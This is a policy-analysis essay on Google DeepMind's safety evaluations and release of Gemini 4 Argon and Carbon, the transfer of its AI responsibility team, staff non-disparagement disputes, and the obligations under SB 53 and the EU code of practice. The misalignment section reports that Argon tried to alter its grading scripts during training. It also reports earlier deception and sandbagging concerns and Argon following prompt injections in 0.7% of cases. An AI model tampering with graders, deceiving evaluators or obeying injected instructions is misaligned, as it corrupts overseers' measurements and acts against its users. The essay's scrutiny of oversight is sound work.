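A harder problem is that an experiment can be too small to detect an effect that would do serious harm across millions of users. Suppose that 10% of people would make a harmful financial decision anyway, and that a manipulative chatbot raises this to 10.5%. Among 10 million users, the chatbot would cause 50,000 extra harmful decisions. But researchers would need about 58,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than took part in Google DeepMind's experiment. The framework's wording doesn't fit this case very well either, because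 the total harm could be severe even though the chatbot didn't "substantially" change most people's behavior.

The framework has no tracked capability level (TCL) for manipulation or cyberattacks. TCLs are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A chatbot that helped criminals defraud thousands of pensioners might stay below the critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation, and no lower threshold would cover it.

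#### Manipulation and the team's psychological research

The AI responsibility team studied how chatbots affect the people who use them, which is related to manipulation but broader. A chatbot could make a lonely teenager increasingly dependent on it even if nobody told it to manipulate anyone. That risk involves no attacker, so a good result on the manipulation CCL would be very weak evidence that the risk is low.

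It isn't known whether Helen King's team ran Argon's manipulation tests. Google DeepMind advertised for a psychologist whose work would include designing evaluation protocols, so the team at least wanted people with suitable skills. If it did run the tests, its new position in global affairs may matter most here. Politicians might not follow the details of a chemistry test, but their jobs depend on voters, so they would notice a finding that Gemini can change voters' minds about public policy. Lobbyists would have to explain that finding to them, and so would have more reason to care about its wording than the engineers in Google DeepMind did, though nothing suggests that the lobbyists interfered with the Argon report.

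Some outside evidence on earlier Gemini models was unfavorable. The research organization FAR.AI tests whether models try to persuade people of extreme views, without measuring whether they succeed. In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried almost every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and less often on plainly harmful subjects. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI reported that the GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had got worse.

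Google DeepMind's own tests of Gemini 3 Pro suggested that attempting persuasion isn't the same as succeeding at it. FAR.AI's result is therefore a reason to look closely at how readily Argon attempts persuasion, but it can't show whether Argon is near the CCL. The section on outside manipulation testing in Google's report is at most about a page long.

### Machine-learning research

Google has two CCLs for machine-learning research, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for automating the work of whole research teams. Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which suggests that Argon was below the acceleration level. It also reported that some components were "getting automated, but humans remain involved". This suggests that Argon was below the automation level, since a model that could replace a whole team wouldn't need people to stay involved.

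The two findings are compatible because coding is only one part of research. In a hypothetical 100-day project, researchers might spend 30 days writing code and 70 days choosing ideas, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting results. If a model writes the code in 3 days, the project takes 73 days. If the researchers then spend 10 days checking that code, the project takes 83 days, so the team works only about 20% faster even though the model does most of the coding.

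Google removed the numbers from this threshold in 2025, so whether 20% would count as "significant" is a matter of judgment. That judgment is important because small gains compound if each model helps to build the next one.

Google's method seems to have changed since Gemini 3 Pro, which it judged mainly by the model's low score on a few research tasks. For Argon, Google added what it called a holistic assessment, which considers AI development as a whole. This fits the acceleration level better, since that level's definition refers to effects that a model's use has already had.

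It also makes evaluators more dependent on developers. A chemist can test a model's knowledge of synthesis with little help from the people who built it. To tell whether AI research has sped up, evaluators need to know how long projects used to take, which tasks engineers now give to models and how often they discard the results. Developers may not know this, and someone who enjoys using a coding model can easily overestimate the time it saves. If King's team does any of this work, its members' worry about losing touch with the Gemini developers is especially relevant. Public accounts of the team's duties don't mention such work, so another team may have done the assessment.

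### Misalignment

For misalignment, Google uses the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Gemini 3 Pro had failed most of its tests of these skills. Google's assessment of Argon against this TCL takes up about four pages, and its assessment of the wider risk of losing control of the model takes up about 11 more. The second assessment includes roughly three pages on its key assumptions, which is good practice because every argument that a model is safe rests on claims that could be false. For instance, Google DeepMind's acceptance of Gemini 3 Pro's occasional deception depended partly on the model being bad at hiding it.

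A separate alignment assessment covers "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task in a way its author didn't intend, and overreach means doing more than the user authorized. During training, Argon reportedly tried to alter the scripts that graded its work.

A model can behave this way without a hidden plan against humans, because training rewards it for high scores and changing the script may be the easiest way to get one. But if the attempt succeeds, training rewards the tampering and makes it more likely in future. There may also have been more attempts than Google caught, since successful tampering would look like good work.

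In the other tests too, a model that tampers with its grading script makes high scores misleading, just as sandbagging makes low scores misleading. If Argon tampered with a grader, Google would have to examine how it solved a coding or hacking task before counting the task as a success, as experts did when Gemini 3 Pro took unintended shortcuts in two cyber challenges.

Google trained Argon against some of this behavior. According to Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian summary of Google's safety post, the model learned to respect the boundaries of the systems it works in, report negative results honestly and stop to ask a person for confirmation. Such training probably helps, but a model might learn to behave well mainly in situations that resemble its training.

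Google also tested prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page, email or piece of code cause a model to do something its user didn't ask for. Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of cases. The risk is low for someone who asks a few questions a day, but an agent that faced 100 independent attacks of the same difficulty would have about a 50% chance of following at least one (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰), so companies still have to limit what an agent can do without permission.

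### How Google released Argon and Carbon

Google released both models to security specialists first and to a wider group 13 days later.

| Date in 2026 | What Google released | Who could use or read it |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Argon, without cyber guardrails | Vetted cyber defenders |
| October 13 | Argon | Developers, businesses and paying Gemini app subscribers |
| October 13 | Argon's safety post, with the accompanying safety report | Anyone |
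| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Trusted defenders |
| November 10 (reported) | Gemini 4 Carbon | A wider group |

On September 30, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defense that would be "rolling out soon". Google said the same day that it would withhold its most powerful model from the public for now, according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Members of the Fairwind Program, Google's scheme for trusted access, got Argon first and without its cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

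The restricted release was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had the same tool, but two weeks is a short time for that. A software company might fix a serious flaw within days, but hospitals can take much longer to install the repair on equipment they can't easily switch off. The restricted release also produced little evidence about most of the other risks, because security specialists looking for software flaws are unlikely to discover, for example, that a chatbot manipulates people.

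Google made Argon widely available on October 13. Riley (2026) reported on the consumer release in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers*. The launch announcement, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is timestamped 16:00 UTC. Dragan and Popa's safety post followed two hours later, so ordinary users of Argon got the safety information essentially on time. By comparison, Google had taken 22 days to publish even a brief model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

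The vetted defenders got access 13 days before Google published the safety report. Google may have finished its tests before September 30 and published the results later, or it may have relied on the Frontier Safety Framework's exception for low-risk releases.

It is debatable whether the first release was low-risk. Vetting users makes deliberate misuse less likely, but a thief who took over a vetted user's account would have got a model without cyber guardrails. A useful safety case for such a release would therefore have to cover vetting and account security, which matter much less for the public version.

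The wait hurt Google commercially, because the company was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Holding back a finished flagship for 13 days is some evidence that safety concerns affected the release. The wait also helped Google, because declaring a model too powerful for the public is strong advertising for its abilities.

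#### Carbon and the criticism of Argon's report

Google announced Carbon only 15 days after Argon's safety report. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called Carbon Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Deutscher (2026), in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, also emphasized its security skills. Conclusions about Argon would go out of date quickly in these two areas, since a model that can work longer without help can take over more of a research project or a cyberattack.

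*Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (The Culled Criterion, 2026) reports that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, and that Google ran the published tests without guardrails. The article is partly AI-written, so the figure may be inaccurate. Testing without guardrails is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the score doesn't show how much of that ability an ordinary user could use.

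The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had complained that Carbon largely invalidated his review of Argon's safety documents. Outsiders had about two weeks to read Argon's report of more than 90 pages, question Google about it and publish their criticism before Carbon, a stronger model, replaced Argon.

Google could fairly answer that it first released Carbon only to trusted defenders. If the reported date of the wider release is right, Argon remained the strongest publicly available Gemini model until November 10, four weeks after its safety report. Four weeks is long enough to read the report carefully, but too short for outside researchers to repeat a trial with hundreds of participants.

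### Who decided

Dragan and Popa presented Argon's safety case to the public, and Kavukcuoglu signed the announcements of both models. Google's Launch Review forum presumably approved both releases, although Kavukcuoglu may have had the power to overrule it.

There is no known report that the AI responsibility team delayed either model or changed the terms of its release. If cautious evaluators had influence, one would expect restricted releases like these, but Google's security staff could also have asked for the restrictions. The restrictions were also mainly about cyberattacks, and it is unclear whether King's team tests for those.

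Better evidence would be that Google delayed a launch because a test was unfinished, or added a safeguard after a warning from the team, as Anthropic reportedly did with Claude Opus 4. Any similar effect King's team had on Argon could have come before the transfer, when the testers still worked in the lab. Carbon came out eight weeks after the planned move, so decisions about it would be a somewhat better test of the new arrangement.

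## Staff speech, departures and legal duties after the move

If Google's risk tests got worse after the move and the company didn't admit it, the testers would probably notice first. Outsiders would see only the published results, which might look similar to earlier ones. Since the move, some Google DeepMind staff have demanded more freedom to criticize the company, and several researchers have explained publicly why they left. None of them is known to have belonged to the AI responsibility team or to have objected to its transfer. The dispute over criticism still affects the team, because some of its members may have signed the same contracts.

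### The lifetime ban on criticism

The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. She objected to Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon's cloud computing contract with Israel, and decided to leave on the day in April when Google's Pentagon agreement became public, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). News of the AI responsibility team's transfer came four months later. Liguori formally resigned on October 20 and spoke to the press despite having signed an agreement never to disparage Google.

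Her interviews led other British employees to check their own contracts, and some found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital (2026), a technology news site. On November 3 the Washington Post reported on the dispute. It had seen a contract whose ban on criticism continued indefinitely after the employee left, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish summary of the report. Two current employees told the Post that such clauses made it harder to warn the public about the possible consequences of AI. Dozens of people joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal message platform, and some posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

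These non-disparagement clauses can stop an employee from criticizing the company even when every fact is already public. Under a strict one, a chemist who had left Google could get into trouble for saying that a published trial was too small. Several news sites called the clauses nondisclosure agreements, but those stop employees from revealing secrets, such as the results of an unpublished test.

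Google responded that it doesn't enforce the ban against former employees, and an executive told British staff the same. It had also recently removed the post-employment part of the ban from new staff's contracts. A spokesperson told the Post, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility," according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*.

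Staff want Google to change the existing contracts too. A later executive could abandon an assurance about enforcement more easily than a signed amendment, and a former employee deciding whether to speak to a journalist may not want to rely on an assurance. OpenAI went further in a similar dispute in 2024, when it wrote to former employees to release them from their non-disparagement clauses. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, quotes a Google DeepMind employee who said of the old clause that if Google can't enforce it, "the reason is to basically intimidate people." That may be unfair to whoever wrote the contract, since companies often copy standard terms without much thought, but the clause can discourage people from speaking regardless of what Google intended.

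Google's concession also does little for current employees. The company reportedly removed only the part of the ban that applied after someone left, so a tester who wanted to criticize a Gemini release publicly might still have to resign first. It isn't known how many people have the old clause, or whether any of them are on the AI responsibility team.

#### What British law already allows

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a contract term void if it would prevent a worker from making a "protected disclosure". A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a danger to someone's health or safety.

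A warning that Gemini could help someone make a nerve agent might well qualify for whistleblower protection. But the rules are stricter for going to a newspaper than for telling an employer. Among other things, the worker must usually have already raised the matter or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, and going to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances. A general complaint that Google has become careless would be much harder to defend than a specific warning about one test. Few chemists would want to risk speaking out if they might not know whether they were protected until an employment tribunal ruled.

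#### Raising a concern inside Google

Google also says staff can report safety concerns internally. For many problems that is the best first step, because a manager, unlike a journalist, can repeat a bad test within days.

Two disputes over Gaza raise some doubt about how Google treats internal criticism. Liguori told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss Project Nimbus at a meeting, and that someone deleted links she had posted to news articles containing the word "genocide". The stated reason was a policy against aggressive language. An AI research engineer has also brought a legal claim that Google DeepMind unlawfully dismissed them after they raised concerns about Gaza in internal forums, emails and flyers, according to Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). Foxglove, which campaigns for technology workers' rights, supports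 the engineer, and its account is one side of a legal case.

Neither dispute was about testing models. Google might treat a biologist who questions a trial quite differently from an engineer who accuses it of complicity in war crimes, since questioning trials is part of the biologist's job. But people on the AI responsibility team can see what happened to colleagues who spoke up, and some may become more cautious.

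### Bilal Chughtai and other departures

On September 14, 2026, Bilal Chughtai, who had researched AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote on social media that AI could kill everyone. The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg report, wrote that Chughtai was very worried about AI's default path but still thought people could develop it safely. Chughtai's LinkedIn profile listed a new job at BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. Google didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

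The post appeared about two weeks after the AI responsibility team was due to move, but Chughtai's published reasons concern the direction of AI in general. Chughtai may also have left well before the move. The Russian news site Life (2026) says Chughtai left in July, although no stronger source confirms this.

Josh Engels, another researcher, left Google DeepMind and warned that advanced systems could cause serious harm within five years, according to Kanchwala in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. Like Chughtai, Engels was worried about where AI is heading, and there is no sign that the transfer played a part. Others, such as Alex Turner in June, left over the Pentagon agreement.

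These resignations are poor evidence about the quality of Google's tests, because a researcher can think both that AI is very dangerous and that Google's chemical weapons tests are excellent. The departures could still affect testing if they leave the testers with fewer people at the lab to ask for help, but nobody has reported such an effect.

Andreas Kirsch, the research scientist who had publicly criticized the Pentagon agreement, published an essay called "Trust is not Governance" in June, about two months before news of the transfer. The title is still relevant to the assurances Helen King gave her team, because they may not be written rules.

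### The union campaign

The campaign for union recognition at Google DeepMind also started before the move and was about other issues. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at the lab who voted were in favor of asking Google for recognition. The members wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries, Fortune (2026) reported. They also wanted independent ethics oversight and a right to refuse projects. Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show how many of the lab's employees support the campaign.

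On May 20, the Communication Workers Union announced in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that its members would enter talks toward formal recognition, which it called "an historic first". The same day, Google DeepMind said it had declined voluntary recognition but would join talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The two accounts differ but are compatible, since the talks could still lead to recognition.

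A recognized union could help a tester if Google threatened to dismiss them, which might make people more willing to report problems. The union probably wouldn't get a say in where Google puts its evaluators. Google declined a request to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, the same subjects that Britain's compulsory recognition procedure normally covers. The demand for independent ethics oversight is more relevant to the AI responsibility team's situation, but Google would have to agree to negotiate over it.

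### The DeepMind Institute

On September 16, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its effects on society. Shane Legg is its managing editor and runs it with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. The institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public and to show a range of views, according to *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026).

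The first essays covered economic policy, global access to AI, human flourishing and "reasoning transparency" (whether people can follow how a model reaches its answers). Authors can come from inside or outside Google. A later essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026), argued that AGI may arrive as large groups of cooperating AI agents instead of one very capable model.

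The DeepMind Institute has no announced role in testing Gemini or approving its release. The Anthropic Institute, by contrast, took in the team that tests Claude for dangerous capabilities. The DeepMind Institute's launch essay names cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, but the institute says its essays "should not be read as Google's official view" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

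The DeepMind Institute could still help the testers somewhat. If it accepted an essay by a member of King's team on what Google's evaluations miss, the author would have a prominent place to publish and two of the lab's co-founders as editors. But the author would presumably still need Google's permission to discuss unpublished results, and publishing the essay wouldn't force Google to repeat a weak test.

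### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Google's revenue is far above that threshold, and at least one of its models has very likely exceeded the computing threshold.

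SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few dangers, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law therefore clearly covers the AI responsibility team's weapons tests, but not most of its work on how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

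#### The published framework

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The framework must also describe the internal governance that makes sure the company does all this.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers many of the same topics but includes very little about governance. If Google relies on it to comply with SB 53, California's attorney general might reasonably ask for more detail, though the law doesn't specify how much is enough.

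A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. Google might have had to justify the transfer publicly under this rule if its framework had specified where the AI responsibility team belonged. The law therefore gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

The law regulates the timing of safety information more closely. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators took part, by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Google would probably break the law if it published this information 22 days late, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a model above the computing threshold. Early access may also count as deployment, unless its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Vetted security specialists received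 Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before the long safety report came out, so it is unclear whether Google met the requirement. It may have done so with a shorter document, or Argon may have been below the threshold.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a company manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A lobbyist who deleted an alarming result from a summary could therefore create a legal problem for Google. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Google could easily afford, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably be a stronger deterrent.

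#### Protection for people who assess risk

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits the CBRN testers on King's team well, but it may not fit the team's psychologists or an engineer elsewhere at Google who sees something worrying.

A company can't punish these employees for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it can't use a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. The protection covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, so it doesn't cover talking to the Washington Post.

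Suppose a biologist on the team believes that a model gives novices real help with a dangerous pathogen, and that a manager in global affairs called the result inconclusive to avoid trouble with governments. Under SB 53, the biologist could report this to the attorney general, and Google could not use a non-disparagement clause to defend retaliation. The biologist would have a much weaker case if the only complaint were that the team heard about new Gemini features too late, as staff feared it would.

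Large developers also have to give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. They must give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. Employees therefore have a legal route to the company's leadership that doesn't depend on Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, or Kent Walker, who heads global affairs.

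These protections are part of California's labor law, so they may not help a tester in London, who would probably have to rely on British whistleblowing law. That law covers more kinds of wrongdoing but wasn't written with AI evaluations in mind. Google hasn't published how many team members work in California and how many in London.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks". These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, about a month before the planned transfer. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Alphabet would be more than $12 billion.

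The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that gives companies one way to show they comply. Google signed the whole code, including its chapter on safety and security. Walker, who is now in charge of the organization that received Google's evaluators, announced the decision that month and complained that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

#### Qualified evaluators and outside tests

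The safety chapter requires evaluation teams to have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are testing. A team that lost its chemists could fall short of the code even if it stayed the same size. Companies must also give evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering support, and suitable access to the model, including versions with few safeguards.

This covers most of what King promised her team, and it comes from a document that Google can't revise by itself. It does less to protect the informal knowledge that staff were worried about losing. The code requires companies to give people who manage systemic risks access to the information they need, but a regulator would find it very hard to prove that developers had stopped mentioning their plans in casual conversation.

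A company that signs the code must also bring in qualified, independent outside evaluators for each model. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one the company has already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched early but couldn't find anyone suitable. Google's report on Argon has sections on outside testing for several risks. If outside evaluators found a dangerous skill that King's team had missed, and Google published the finding or gave it to the Commission, that would be some of the best evidence that the internal tests had become weaker.

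#### Who is responsible for what

The code's section on allocating responsibility comes closest to a rule on where evaluators belong. It describes four kinds of responsibility, and a company that assigns them as the table shows can generally assume it has met the requirement. Google hasn't published its assignments, so the last column is a guess based on people's jobs.

| Responsibility | Who should have it | Likely holder at Google after the move |
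|---|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body | A committee of Alphabet's board |
| Managing the risks that models create | Executives who run research or products | Kavukcuoglu |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who doesn't run research or product development | Walker or King |
| Checking that the whole system works | Internal audit or outside assessors | Alphabet's internal auditors |

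Google could use the third row to justify the transfer, since Walker fits the description better than Kavukcuoglu does. But King may already have fitted it, because she didn't develop models herself and the rule concerns the executive's own duties, not their manager's. Google hasn't mentioned the code as a reason for the move.

The code doesn't exclude executives who lobby governments from this role, but it recommends that companies encourage unbiased risk assessments by setting appropriate incentives and giving the staff who assess risks enough independence. A regulator could use that recommendation to question an arrangement in which policy staff edited test results before anyone else saw the testers' own conclusions.

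Neither SB 53 nor the code restricts which department a company's evaluators work in. Google could have left the AI responsibility team in Google DeepMind, moved it to global affairs or put it under finance, as long as the team had the skills, resources and access to do its work properly.

The Commission can check Google's account of that work. Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model, which can contain more than the public version. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand further documents and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It could then compare the results with those of King's team.
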